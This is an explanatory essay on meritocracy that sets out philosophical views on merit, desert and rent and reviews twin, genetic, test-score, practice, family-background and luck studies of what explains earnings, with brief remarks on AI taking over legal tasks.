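# Talent, Effort and Luck in Careers, and How to Judge What AI Does to Them

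## What the argument over merit is about

A meritocracy is a society in which positions and income go to people according to merit. The argument over it is about why some people earn more than others and whether they should. Suppose two people each work fifty hours a week in the same office building. One cleans it, and the other drafts contracts for a law firm and earns ten times as much. Their hours don't explain the gap, so any justification for it must rest on something else.

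People give several reasons for a lawyer earning more than a cleaner, and often switch between them. The lawyer may be better at something difficult, or she may have studied for seven years while the cleaner was already earning. Perhaps the firm agreed to the salary and should honour it, or perhaps no firm could keep a competent lawyer for less. Somebody will reply that she had clever parents who could afford a good school, and that none of this is to her credit. Each remark relies on a different idea, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these ideas as one.

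### The terms

Merit means the qualities or achievements relevant to a position or reward, so it changes with the position. The ability to spot an ambiguous clause is a merit in a contract lawyer but not in a cleaner. Aristotle argued that the best flutes should go to the best flute players, whatever family they come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), an entry by the philosopher Thomas Mulligan, distinguishes merit from the results it produces. Mulligan imagines a widget factory with racist workers. Daryl is more skilled and more careful than John, but he would make fewer widgets there because the other workers dislike his race. Hiring John would lead to more output, even though Daryl has more merit.

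It is often unclear which traits count as merit. Suppose a law firm has two applicants, and the weaker lawyer has rich friends who would become clients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* uses this case to suggest that any detailed rule for hiring on merit will be controversial, because the firm could argue that hiring the weaker lawyer would do more for its profits.

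Desert is a moral claim to something because of what one is or has done, regardless of the rules. An entitlement is a claim that the rules create. Mulligan's entry illustrates the difference with a footrace in which every blonde runner gets a ten-second head start, and a blonde finishes just ahead of a brunette. The blonde is entitled to the medal under the rules, but the brunette ran faster and deserves it, so anyone who cares about desert will want a different race. A libertarian will think the blonde should have the medal if everybody entered freely and knew about the head start, because there is no deeper standard for judging the race. The same distinction applies to pay. Brouwer (2025), in *Meritocracy*, mentions a bank's chief executive who meets every condition for a bonus in her contract but has also loaded the bank with too much debt. She is entitled to the bonus but may not deserve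 it.

A person's ability to do something valued is partly inborn and partly learned, and talent is the inborn part. A child who remembers a long passage after one hearing has a talent for memorizing, and a lawyer's ability to recall the right precedent is partly built on that talent. Effort is the work a person chooses to put in, over a day or over years of training, such as the Saturdays a law student spends in the library. Brute luck is good or bad fortune that does not result from a gamble one chose to take. Having parents who read to you is brute luck, but losing a bet at the races is not.

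On these definitions talent is itself brute luck, which makes it harder to argue that people deserve what their talent brings them. Most people accept that a person can deserve something only on the basis of what she is responsible for, so nobody deserves prison for someone else's crime. The lawyer's claim looks stronger if her ability came from hard work than if she was born with it. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that this ruled out claims to deserve income altogether, and critics have disputed his view since.

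Formal equality of opportunity, the weaker form, requires open competition, in which anyone may apply and the best-qualified applicant gets the post. The British philosopher Bernard Williams showed how little this can achieve. In his example, a hereditary warrior class rules a society and agrees to choose its future members by an examination open to everyone. The examination is fair, but the class's membership doesn't change, because only the children of the rich have eaten well enough to grow strong and pass. Substantive equality of opportunity, the stronger form, also requires that people have a fair chance to acquire the qualifications, which here would mean food and training for the poor children. In Rawls's demanding version, two people with the same native talent and ambition have the same prospects whatever family they come from. Differences in talent would remain, as would the resulting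 differences in pay.

Economic rent is pay above the amount needed to keep someone or something in its present use. If the lawyer would go on doing the same job for $120,000 and the firm pays her $300,000, then $180,000 of her salary is rent. If she can command it because few others can do what she does, it is a rent to ability. The entry on meritocracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an older sort of example, a wild orchard whose owner charges people to pick the fruit although the trees would bear without him. It describes rents as payments unrelated to a person's contribution, and counts them as unjust for that reason. This description fits the orchard owner better than the lawyer, who may be collecting a large rent while doing very valuable work, so it matters which case a critic has in mind when calling top pay "rent".

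### Where the word came from

The idea of meritocracy is much older than the word. China's imperial examinations, which began under the Sui dynasty (581–618), let candidates compete for office by written test. The English word dates from the 1950s and is usually credited to the British sociologist Michael Young, for his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958). Three other English academics, Jean Floud, Alan Fox and Paul Lamartine Yates, had used it in print two years earlier, but they moved in the same left-wing circles as Young, so he may still have invented it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that Hannah Arendt used it in 1954 is wrong, because her essay "The Crisis in Education" came out in 1958 and the word appears only in later, edited reprints. The early English users meant it as a criticism.

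Young's narrator, a contented member of the elite, looks back from 2033 on a Britain that has stopped sorting people by birth and now sorts them by tested ability. It defines merit as intelligence plus effort (I + E = M), so intelligence alone is not enough. Young worries that people will accept the results because the rule sounds fair. Under the old aristocracy, a poor man could tell himself that he had never had a chance. Once the tests have ranked everybody, the people at the top believe they deserve their success, and the people at the bottom, having failed repeatedly, come to agree with them. Machines have replaced unskilled labour, and a third of adults have become servants. By the end of the book, the elite is becoming hereditary again, and a populist revolt is coming that the narrator thinks may match the French Revolution in scale.

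Young feared that nobody would take the word "meritocracy" seriously because it combined a Latin root with a Greek ending, according to a Brookings *Book review* (2019). But politicians adopted it as praise, and in 2001, shortly before his death, Young asked them to stop, as Brouwer recounts. He objected to people with one particular kind of merit hardening into a class with no room for anyone else, not to appointing people on merit. Littler's *Young and old meritocracy* describes the word as moving "from radical critique to neoliberal tool".

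### Do rewards follow merit, and should they?

Public argument about meritocracy mixes up two questions, the factual one of whether jobs and incomes go to people with merit and the moral one of whether they should. Someone can show that pay in a country is rigged without showing that merit is the wrong standard, or that high earners are very able without showing that they should keep the money.

Who should get a job and whether that person deserves its pay are separate moral questions, and the dispute that follows is mostly about pay. Jahel Queralt, in the Stone Center's *Jahel Queralt Transcript* (2026), defends merit as the rule for filling posts, because it is hard to explain why a school should want anyone other than the best teacher. She rejects the assumption that whoever wins a post fairly also deserves the income and esteem that come with it. On her view, the lawyer could be the right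 person for the job and still have no moral claim to ten times the cleaner's pay.

The Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw answers yes to both questions. In *Spreading the Wealth Around*, Mankiw (2010) proposes that people should get what they deserve, and that a person who contributes more to society deserves a higher income. He thinks markets come close to this because, in a competitive economy, each worker's wage equals the value of his marginal product, the extra output his work adds. Mankiw grants that this textbook result assumes idealised conditions. He wants corrective taxes on people who earn by harming bystanders, and he accepts that a banker whose firm survives on a government bailout does not seem to deserve his bonus. But he regards such cases as exceptions, and has since written that, on his reading of the evidence, most of the very wealthy got rich by making large contributions.

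Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, accepts much of the principle but disputes the facts. Both men cite Steve Jobs as somebody who earned his fortune. Mulligan contrasts him with Stan O'Neal, the chief executive who left Merrill Lynch with $162 million after the firm posted a $2 billion quarterly loss, and argues that high American incomes are largely rents. He also holds that nobody deserves rewards won in a competition where people started with unequal opportunities. He cites estimates that the elasticity between parents' and children's earnings is about 0.6 in the United States and 0.2 in Canada and Denmark. It would be 1 in a pure aristocracy and near 0 in a meritocracy. In an interview, 3:16's *Meritocracy Rules*, he argues for high top tax rates, an end to inheritance, and no affirmative action, a combination that fits neither party. His just society would still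 be unequal, but much less so.

Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, takes nearly the opposite view. According to an LSE review of his book *The Meritocracy Trap*, he argues that rich American parents pass on advantage mainly by buying their children an elite education, and that the resulting skill is now worth more to the heirs than property or shares. On this account, high earners do have the abilities that employers pay for. Markovits sees that as the fault in the system, because rich children will win such a contest even when nobody cheats. He has called merit a sham, and meritocracy "the single greatest obstacle to equal opportunities in America today". If merit includes bought training, he thinks rewards follow it, but if merit has to be fairly acquired, he agrees with Mulligan on the facts.

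The philosopher Anca Gheaus answers the moral question with a firmer no. In a post for the blog Justice Everywhere, *What is the value of (even fair) equality of opportunity*, she imagines two children who want the same job equally badly and would gain equally from it. One has more talent, and the other has more support from her parents. Apart from which of them would serve the public better, Gheaus sees no moral difference in who gets the job, since either child would win by luck. She does want competent doctors, but thinks a minimum standard would be enough for many posts. Her position on the facts is less clear. She starts from British immobility and writes about societies she regards as unjust, which puts her with those who think rewards do not now follow merit. But she thinks people worry too much about this, and that the size of the prizes matters more than who has a fair chance of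 winning them.

| | Pay should follow merit | Pay should not follow merit |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay mostly follows merit now** | Mankiw | Markovits (if bought training counts as merit) |
| **Pay mostly does not follow merit now** | Mulligan | Gheaus |

The grid helps show what kind of evidence could change whose mind. A good measurement of how much top pay reflects contribution would settle much of the disagreement between Mankiw and Mulligan. Some moral disagreement would remain, because Mulligan discounts a claim that rests on an unequal start, while Mankiw's principle depends only on what a person contributed. No measurement would get Mankiw and Gheaus to agree. Mankiw likewise says that data alone cannot decide his dispute with the utilitarians, who would set taxes to maximise total welfare.

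AI matters to all of this because it can now do much of the work that employers used to pay highly able people to do. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), an economic model of work with AI, lists drafting standard contracts and checking legal citations among the tasks that AI tools take over. The lawyer on the ninth floor spent years learning to do both. Someone who chose a profession at twenty because few people could do it may find at thirty-five that many can, so the value of an ability may change within a single career.

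## How much ability, effort, family and chance explain earnings

Mankiw and Mulligan disagree partly about a factual question, how far high pay goes to people with unusual ability who work hard. Geneticists, economists and sociologists have tried to measure this, usually as a share of the variance in earnings. Variance is the average squared distance of people's earnings from the mean, so it grows as earnings spread out. If schooling explains 10% of the variance in earnings, the variance among people with the same schooling is, on average, 10% smaller than in the whole population.

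The share of variance that a factor explains describes differences in earnings between people in one place at one time. If genes explain 30% of the variance, that doesn't mean $30,000 of a $100,000 income is genetic. A cause that affects everyone equally has a share of zero, even if it does a great deal for incomes, as courts and roads do in Sweden.

### Inborn ability

Talent is hard to observe because a child old enough to take a test has already had years of family life and school. Researchers therefore compare relatives. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins have more similar earnings than fraternal twins, researchers using the classic twin method attribute the extra similarity to genes. They use it to estimate heritability, the share of the variance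 in a trait associated with genetic differences in a given population.

Suppose the earnings of identical twins correlate at 0.5 and those of fraternal twins at 0.3. Fraternal twins have half the genetic overlap of identical twins, so the difference of 0.2 is half the genetic effect, and heritability is 0.4. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation counts as shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children of one family alike. The other 0.5 of the variation in earnings comes from everything that makes even identical twins differ, including illness, chance meetings, free choices and errors in the data.

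*Heritability of Lifetime Income* (Hyytinen, Ilmakunnas and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to Finnish twins born between 1950 and 1957. It averaged fifteen years of earnings from official records, since one year's pay can mislead when somebody is ill or between jobs. Genes accounted for 54% of the variance among men and 24% among women, and the shared environment for almost nothing. With twenty years of earnings, the men's figure stayed a little above half but the women's rose to about 40%, so the estimates are not very precise. Fraternal twin brothers were less than half as alike in earnings as identical ones, which gives the shared environment a negative share under the formula above. To account for this, the researchers allowed for genes that have more effect in combination than singly. But identical twins may also be more alike for reasons other than their genes.

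Bingley, Cappellari and Tatsiramos (2023), in *On the Origins of Socio-Economic Inequalities*, tested that possibility in Denmark. The classic method assumes that people choose partners without regard to genes, that gene effects add up, that genes have the same effects in every environment, that genes and environments are uncorrelated, and that identical twins share their environments no more than fraternal twins do. The economists tested all of these assumptions except that genes and environments are uncorrelated. To see whether gene effects vary with environment, they used a school reform that had affected the parents' generation. For the other tests, they added the twins' spouses and first-born children, bringing the sample to about 80,000 people. Including the children helps because the child of an identical twin shares as many genes with the parent's twin as with the parent, but grows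 up with only the parent.

The equal-environments assumption failed badly. Identical twins shared far more of their surroundings than fraternal twins did, and the classic method had counted the effects of this extra sharing as genetic. For years of schooling, the genetic share fell from about a third to 9%, and the share explained by shared environments rose to half. For earnings, income and wealth, genes explained about 15% and shared environments about 35%. In the revised version, *On the Origins of Socioeconomic Inequalities*, Bingley, Cappellari and Tatsiramos (2024) put the genetic share of those three outcomes at 14 to 16%. Identical twins may end up in similar surroundings because their genes give them similar tastes, in which case some of the environmental share is an indirect effect of genes. That makes 15% a cautious figure for the genetic share, but it doesn't show that families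 hardly matter.

Geneticists can also check for genetic influence on income without relying on twins. They scan many people's genomes for variants associated with higher income and add up the variants' tiny effects into a single score for each person, called a polygenic index. Kweon, Burik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Associations between common genetic variants and income*, using data from twelve countries and an effective sample of 668,288. They found 162 relevant stretches of the genome. A copy of the typical variant is associated with 0.3% more income, or about $169 a year at median American full-time pay. The whole index predicted between 1% and 5% of the variance in income.

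Even the small share of income differences that the genetic index predicts overstates the effect of a person's own genes. Parents who carry income-raising variants also tend to have more money and live in better neighbourhoods, so their children get both the variants and those advantages. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because which half of a parent's genes each child receives is random. When Kweon and colleagues compared British siblings and adjusted for the parents' scores, the index kept only about a quarter of its predictive power, or roughly 1% of the variance in occupational income.

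In *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories*, Lombardi, Jandarova and colleagues (2026) followed 51,056 Finns for up to 25 years after they finished their education. People with high and low scores on a genetic index for education started with similar incomes at employers of similar quality. After ten years, someone at the 90th percentile of the index earned €3,262 a year more than someone at the 10th, and after 25 years €7,534 more. The gap came mostly from graduates with high scores moving to better-paying firms. Among people who had stopped at secondary school, a high score brought no gain. The researchers also had both parents' DNA for 12,871 people, and adjusting for it cut the gap in lifetime income by 71%. The father's score predicted a child's income better than the child's own score did, which is consistent with fathers passing on jobs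 and contacts.

Heritability estimates from relatives and from DNA differ even within one population. *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway* (Ebeltoft, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to Norwegians aged 35 to 45. Comparing siblings and cousins gave a heritability of 30% for income after tax, while comparing the DNA of unrelated people gave 6.5%. The DNA method misses rare variants, so its estimate is probably too low. The family method depends heavily on how much environment cousins are assumed to share. When the paper estimated that amount instead of assuming it was zero, the heritability of wealth dropped from 56% to 25%. The newer work makes it unlikely that genes account for half the variance in earnings in the Nordic countries. A figure nearer a sixth fits the evidence better, though a quarter wouldn't be surprising.

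Newspapers still report the older view that genes matter more than family background. In Lund University's *New twin study highlights the power of genetics*, the personality psychologist Petri Kajonius argues from German twins that the silver spoon "isn't as big as you might think". According to SciTechDaily, researchers measured the education, occupation and income of about 880 people at age 27. The sample is small, the study relies on comparing identical with fraternal twins, and the Finnish income gaps had barely begun to open at that age.

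A highly heritable trait can still be changed, though people often read heritability as a measure of how fixed a trait is. The American sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Illiteracy there would be highly heritable, because the genes for red hair would predict it, but letting those children into school would cure it. *Heritability in the Labour Market* (Brescianini, Cappellari and Checchi, 2024) recounts a similar point by the economist Arthur Goldberger, that glasses correct bad eyesight even if it is largely genetic. Goldberger concluded that heritability is useless for policy. The economist Cornelius Rietveld has replied that it can still show whether the sources of inequality shift when a policy changes, for instance when health insurance begins to pay for glasses.

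The heritable part of earnings can reflect more than talent for the job. Genes also affect health, height, looks and skin colour, and employers may reward or punish any of these. Which genes raise earnings also depends on what employers want. If firms stopped paying for a good memory, the heritability of earnings could fall without anyone's genes changing.

### Measured ability

Tests avoid some of these difficulties by measuring ability itself, inborn and learned together. The best data come from Nordic armies, which tested nearly every young man. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the conscription scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1%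 of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. The researchers suspected that family resources and lucky breaks decide who gets the best-paid jobs, and wrote that they found "no evidence" that people in those jobs were more deserving than men on half the wage.

Within a month, the Finnish economist Marko Terviö looked for the same pattern in Finnish records and did not find it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reported that the Finnish and Swedish curves were nearly identical for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, Finnish ability kept rising with earnings, and rose faster toward the top. Scores on a test of 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership followed a curve of the same shape. Terviö then extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on more than 350,000 men in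 each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners score one standard deviation higher in ability than the median earner, and very few of them have very low scores.

Nobody has explained the disagreement, which Terviö called a mystery. The Swedish data cover wages, while the Finnish data include income from running a business, which may matter if clever Swedes at the top tend to own firms. The Swedish top percentile also contains only about 600 men, against more than 3,000 in Finland. The Finnish and Norwegian result is better supported, and people who quote the plateau as a general law of labour markets are overstating the evidence.

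The shape of the curve is disputed, but in each country a low test score makes reaching the top of the earnings distribution unlikely, while a high score is a poor predictor of who gets there. In Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners scored at about the 80th percentile of the test. A fifth of all men do at least that well, so no more than one in twenty of them can be in the top 1%. Terviö found that the range of scores covering the middle half of men at each earnings level narrowed from 1.5 standard deviations in the lower half of the earnings distribution to 0.9 at the top. This suggests something like a minimum requirement for reaching the top, beyond which other factors determine who gets there.

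*The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) compared test scores at age ten with earnings from 20 to 65 and found that most of the return to early ability comes through education. Kweon and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetic data. After they removed the part of income's genetic signal that is shared with education, the rest had almost no correlation with cognitive performance. They thought this was consistent with people reaching high incomes through connections, inheritance or business ventures.

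Pay can also rise without any change in ability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used Swedish test scores to examine whether the large rise in financial salaries came from banks hiring better people. They found no improvement in the ability of finance workers, either on average or at the top, and concluded that those workers were earning growing rents.

### Effort

Psychologists studying effort ask people how much they practise. Deliberate practice is structured work aimed at getting better at something, such as a violinist repeating a hard passage. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants to estimate how much of the difference in people's performance was associated with deliberate practice. The share was 26% for games such as chess, 21% for music and 18% for sport, but 4% for education and less than 1% for professions.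 A later correction changed these figures slightly but not their order.

The figure for the professions is the least reliable of the five, so it is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that hard work explains careers. Few studies covered professions, and it is much easier to rank chess players than insurance agents. Practice also explained more of the variance in predictable activities like running (24%) than in unpredictable ones like handling an emergency in the air (4%), and most office work is closer to the unpredictable kind. The method of measuring practice mattered too. Practice explained 20% of the variance when people recalled their hours in an interview, but 5% when they kept a log. Good performers may well remember practising more than they did.

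Anders Ericsson, the psychologist whose research lay behind the popular "10,000-hour rule", thought that the three had defined practice too loosely and should have counted only training that a teacher designs for the individual student. He and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that met his standard and found that practice explained 29% of the differences in performance, a figure that more than doubled, to 61%, when they adjusted for errors in measurement. In 2019 Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated Ericsson's original study of violin students, and practice explained 26% of the differences, compared with the 48% implied by his figures. The best students had practised no more than the good ones, about 11,000 hours each by the age of 20, while the least accomplished had practised about 6,000. Practice seems to be necessary for excellence in such fields and to separate serious performers from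 casual ones, but it doesn't distinguish the best from the good.

These findings concern performance and don't show how much of the variance in pay goes with effort, which would require good measures of both over a career. The closest evidence comes from research on grit, the American psychologist Angela Duckworth's name for passion and perseverance toward long-term goals, which she measures by questionnaire. Marcus Credé and two colleagues pooled 88 samples in 2017 and found that grit had a correlation of 0.18 with academic and other performance, which means it accounted for about 3% of the variance. They also found that grit was nearly the same as conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had measured for decades. In 2021 Chen Zissman and Yoav Ganzach compared grit with intelligence in a representative American sample and found that intelligence contributed at least 48 times as much to educational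 success and 13 times as much to success in the job market.

Duckworth's own data support grit more strongly. Among more than 11,000 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, test scores best predicted grades, but grit best predicted who would complete the gruelling first summer. Zissman and Ganzach have a good explanation. West Point admits hardly anyone with low scores, so its cadets differ little in intelligence, and a trait that varies little can't explain much of the difference between them. The same would be true of the partners in a law firm. They may believe that hard work set them apart from their rivals, and they may be right, because they were all selected for ability years earlier.

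Willingness to work is partly heritable. Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied 10,500 Swedish twins in 2014 and estimated that genes account for 40 to 70% of the variance in how much people practise music. When identical twins had practised for very different numbers of hours, the one with more practice was no better at telling apart pitches, melodies and rhythms, though this is little evidence about how well they could play an instrument. Among British sixteen-year-olds, Kaili Rimfeld and colleagues put the heritability of the perseverance part of grit at 37%. In Italy, Brescianini and colleagues found that genes contribute to labour-market attachment. They treated people with the same birthday, birthplace and first letters of the surname as "pseudo-twins", and used the fact that pairs of opposite sex can't be identical.

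These are classic twin estimates, with the bias that the Danish work exposed, so the true shares are probably lower, though unlikely to be zero. Effort therefore probably depends partly on what people are born with, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a serious problem for the idea that people deserve their success.

### Family

Sociologists studying family background usually start from the parents' occupation. In the 1990s the British sociologist Peter Saunders argued that Britain was close to a meritocracy, because ability and motivation predicted people's class as adults better than their parents' class did. Richard Breen and John Goldthorpe reanalysed Saunders's data on people born in Britain in one week of 1958. They measured merit by a test at age eleven, attitudes to school and work, and qualifications. Children from working-class homes needed considerably more merit than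 children of professionals to reach the same jobs. In a follow-up, they found no sign that merit counted for more among people born in 1970 than among those born in 1958.

Breen and Goldthorpe also offered an explanation that needs no difference in ability or ambition. Suppose every family mainly wants its child not to end up in a lower class than the parents. Staying on at school leads to the best jobs, but it costs money and the child may fail. A lawyer's daughter with middling marks will stay on, because leaving at sixteen would almost certainly put her below her parents. A cleaner's daughter with the same marks will take a short vocational course, because it can bring her level with her parents, whereas failing the academic course could leave her with no qualification after two years. Both girls have chosen sensibly, and the difference between them will appear in a data set as a difference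 in effort or choice.

Parents' money matters as well as their class. *Intergenerational income immobility in Finland* (Lucas and Pekkala Kerr, 2013) separated the influence of parents' own earnings, which should reflect heritable earning ability, from that of total family income, which is what the family has to spend. Parents' own earnings had a tiny influence, and family income mattered much more, particularly while parents were educating their children. *Nonlinearities in Intergenerational Earnings Mobility* (Bratsberg, Røed and colleagues, 2007) found that in Denmark, Finland and Norway, sons from the poorest homes do as well as sons from moderately poor ones, but higher up, a father's earnings make more and more difference. In Britain and the United States, a father's earnings matter at every level, so an average figure for mobility doesn't show where in the distribution the advantage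 lies.

The advantage of family background continues after people get the job. Sam Friedman and Daniel Laurison found that, in Britain's top occupations, people from working-class families earned about 16% less than people in the same kinds of job whose parents had been professionals or managers. Differences in education, region and employer accounted for only part of this gap.

The American economist John Roemer turned such findings into a way of dividing up inequality. He sorts the causes of income into circumstances, which people should not be held responsible for, and effort, which is everything else. People with the same circumstances form a type, and Roemer measures a person's effort by their rank within their type. The invented figures below show weekly hours of study at school and later annual pay for two types of equal size.

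| | Lowest third of the type | Middle third | Highest third | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional parents** | 10 hours, $40,000 | 20 hours, $60,000 | 30 hours, $80,000 | $60,000 |
| **Manual-worker parents** | 5 hours, $20,000 | 10 hours, $30,000 | 15 hours, $40,000 | $30,000 |

In Roemer's view, a worker's daughter who studied for 15 hours worked as hard as a professional's daughter who studied for 30, because each studied more than the rest of her type. If workers' children study less on the whole, that is because of crowded flats, evening jobs and weaker schools, which are circumstances too. The calculation therefore counts differences in average pay between types as the effect of circumstances. With pay in thousands of dollars, the variance across all six groups is 392. If everybody earned the average for her type, each person would be 15 above or below the overall mean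 of 45, and the variance would be 225. Circumstances account for 225 out of 392, or 57%, and effort for the remaining 43%.

Estimates of how much earnings inequality comes from circumstances depend on how many circumstances the data record. Studies of rich democracies that use a few facts about parents typically put the share at about 20%. In 2017 Paul Hufe, Andreas Peichl, Roemer and Martin Ungerer argued that children aren't responsible for anything they do before about sixteen, and counted school results and childhood behaviour as circumstances. The share rose to more than two-fifths in the United States and around 30% in Britain. Economists treat such figures as lower bounds because adding a genuine circumstance can only reduce the share attributed to effort, although the estimates can be too high when very few people in the data have the same circumstances. Counting talent as a circumstance,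 as Rawls would want, reduces the share attributed to effort further.

Some people reject the ranking step because they think a person who dislikes studying is responsible for acting on that dislike, even if she picked it up at home. In their view, 15 hours of study should count as the same effort whatever the student's background. Roemer replies that each society has to decide for itself what to count as a circumstance, and that his method only works out what follows from that choice.

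### Chance

No study estimates how much of the variance in earnings is due to chance. Twin studies attribute about half of the variance to whatever makes identical twins differ, but that half includes deliberate choices and errors in the records. Researchers can see the effect of luck only by running the same contest several times, as Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did with pop music in 2006.

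In one experiment, 14,341 visitors to a website listened to songs by unknown bands, rated them and downloaded the ones they liked. The site offered 48 songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their choices gave a rough measure of how good each song was. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many people in the same world had already downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference came from chance and imitation.

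Success was more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and more unequal still when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. It was also harder to predict. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52 Metro, ranked 26th on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

People may copy each other more readily when downloading free songs than when hiring, but early luck also leads to further success when money is at stake. In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues picked 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and gave money to a random half. Other people then backed 70% of the projects that had received a gift and 39% of those that had not. Larger gifts did not help much more than small ones, which suggests a limit to how much a lucky start can help.

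In 2018 van de Rijt, Thijs Bol and Mathijs de Vaan found the same effect in scientific careers. They compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much research money, though the proposals had been about equally good. Part of the difference arose because people who had narrowly lost applied less often afterwards, so their bad luck would look like a lack of effort in later records.

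In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, simulated people of varying skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. If this effect is strong enough, the most successful people are on average less skilled than those just behind them. Highly skilled people succeed often, but there are few of them. If 100 brilliant people each have a 50% chance of a spectacular career and 10,000 fairly able people each have a 2% chance, the first group supplies 50 stars on average and the second supplies 200. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model in detail.

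Keuschnigg and colleagues used this work to predict, before looking at the data, that ability would level off among high earners. The Swedish plateau looks much like the model's output, but the Finnish and Norwegian curves do not. Luck may still matter a great deal in Finland and Norway, since so many men with high scores never reach the top, but the most able men there keep an advantage.

The year a person leaves university is a purer case of luck, because it depends mostly on when they were born. Lisa Kahn followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year they graduated, their wages were about 6 to 7% lower at the start and still about 2.5% lower fifteen years later. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that a typical recession in Canada costs new graduates about 9% of their earnings at first.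 The loss halves within five years and disappears after about ten.

In the Canadian data, people who graduate in a slump start at worse-paying firms and recover by moving to better ones. The most able move quickly, while the least advantaged may never catch up. Lombardi and colleagues found that moves to better-paying firms also lie behind the genetic gap in Finland. Talent raises a graduate's earnings when a better firm has a vacancy, which depends on the year.

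### Why the shares do not add up

The headline figures can't be added together as shares of one total. The 54% for the genes of Finnish men, 35% for the family environment of Danes and 26% for practice at games already come to 115%, without counting chance. These figures come from different countries and measure different outcomes, but they still couldn't be added if one team had measured everything in one population, because the causes work through each other.

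In the invented figures for study and pay, everybody gets $10,000, plus $2,000 for each weekly hour of study, plus another $10,000 for having professional parents. Someone who rejects Roemer's ranking could use this rule to split the variance of 392 by raw hours. Study on its own then accounts for 68% and parents on their own for 6%. The remaining 26% exists only because children with professional parents also study more, so it belongs to neither cause alone. Roemer counts all of that overlap as circumstances, along with the part of study's 68% that comes from the gap in average hours between the two types, which brings the total for circumstances to 57%. Both sides read the data correctly but disagree about who should answer for a habit that a child learned at home, so more data of the same kind would not settle it.

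In other cases, the causes multiply. Suppose one lawyer bills 1,000 hours a year at $100 and another bills 2,000 hours at $300, so they earn $100,000 and $600,000. Giving the first lawyer the other's rate would add $200,000 and giving her the other's hours would add $100,000, but giving her both would add $500,000. The extra $200,000 comes from the combination, so any rule for dividing it between ability and effort would be arbitrary. The Finnish graduates are a real example, because genes associated with tens of thousands of euros in extra earnings among people with degrees were associated with none among people without them.

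The shares also change with the economy. Hyytinen and colleagues calculated the heritability of income for each year in the same group of twins, so the twins' genes stayed constant. Genes explained more of the variance in years when the economy grew faster and in years when incomes were more unequal.

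## Why rare ability is paid so much

Finland's top earners score only somewhat higher than the typical Finnish man on the army's ability test, yet they earn several times as much. Economists start with scarcity to explain why pay can differ far more than ability, and the classic account of scarcity is about farmland.

### From farmland to footballers

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and equipment. In a newly settled country the best land is plentiful, so nobody will pay to use it. As the population grows, farmers have to plough the second grade too. A farmer is then equally well off working second-grade land for nothing or paying ten quarters to use the best, so owners of the best land can charge ten. Once the country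 needs the third grade as well, owners can charge twenty quarters for the best land and ten for the second grade, but nothing for the third.

In Ricardo's example, the best land always yields 100 quarters of corn, and its rent rises only because people have had to turn to worse land. Rent therefore measures the gap in yield between a piece of land and the poorest still in use. Ricardo also pointed out that rent doesn't make corn expensive. If landlords gave up their rents, corn would cost as much as before, and some farmers would "live like gentlemen". In the same way, a football club can pay its striker a lot because fans will pay a lot to watch him, and his pay is not what makes tickets expensive.

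Rent can also fall. If a better crop rotation lets the country feed itself from the two best grades of land, the third goes out of use, the rent of the best land drops from twenty quarters to ten, and the second grade earns no rent. An AI tool that let ordinary lawyers draft as well as good ones could cut the good lawyers' rents in much the same way, though someone else might collect the gain.

A person's rent to ability is what she earns now minus what she would earn in her best other job. In the encyclopedia entry *Economic Rent*, a footballer earns $1 million a year and could otherwise earn $100,000 as a computer programmer, so his rent is $900,000. The CORE Econ textbook's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* also counts effort and enjoyment. If the footballer disliked the training and the injuries so much that he wouldn't play for less than $250,000, his rent would be $750,000.

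How much more someone is paid than it takes to keep them depends heavily on which other job they are compared against. Suppose a footballer earns $1 million and a rival club would pay him $950,000. His own club is paying him only $50,000 more than it must, although he would stay in football for a tenth of his salary. Arguments about top pay often confuse these two comparisons. A company may be right that it would lose its chief executive if it cut her pay, and a critic may also be right that she would do the same kind of work for far less if every company cut pay at once.

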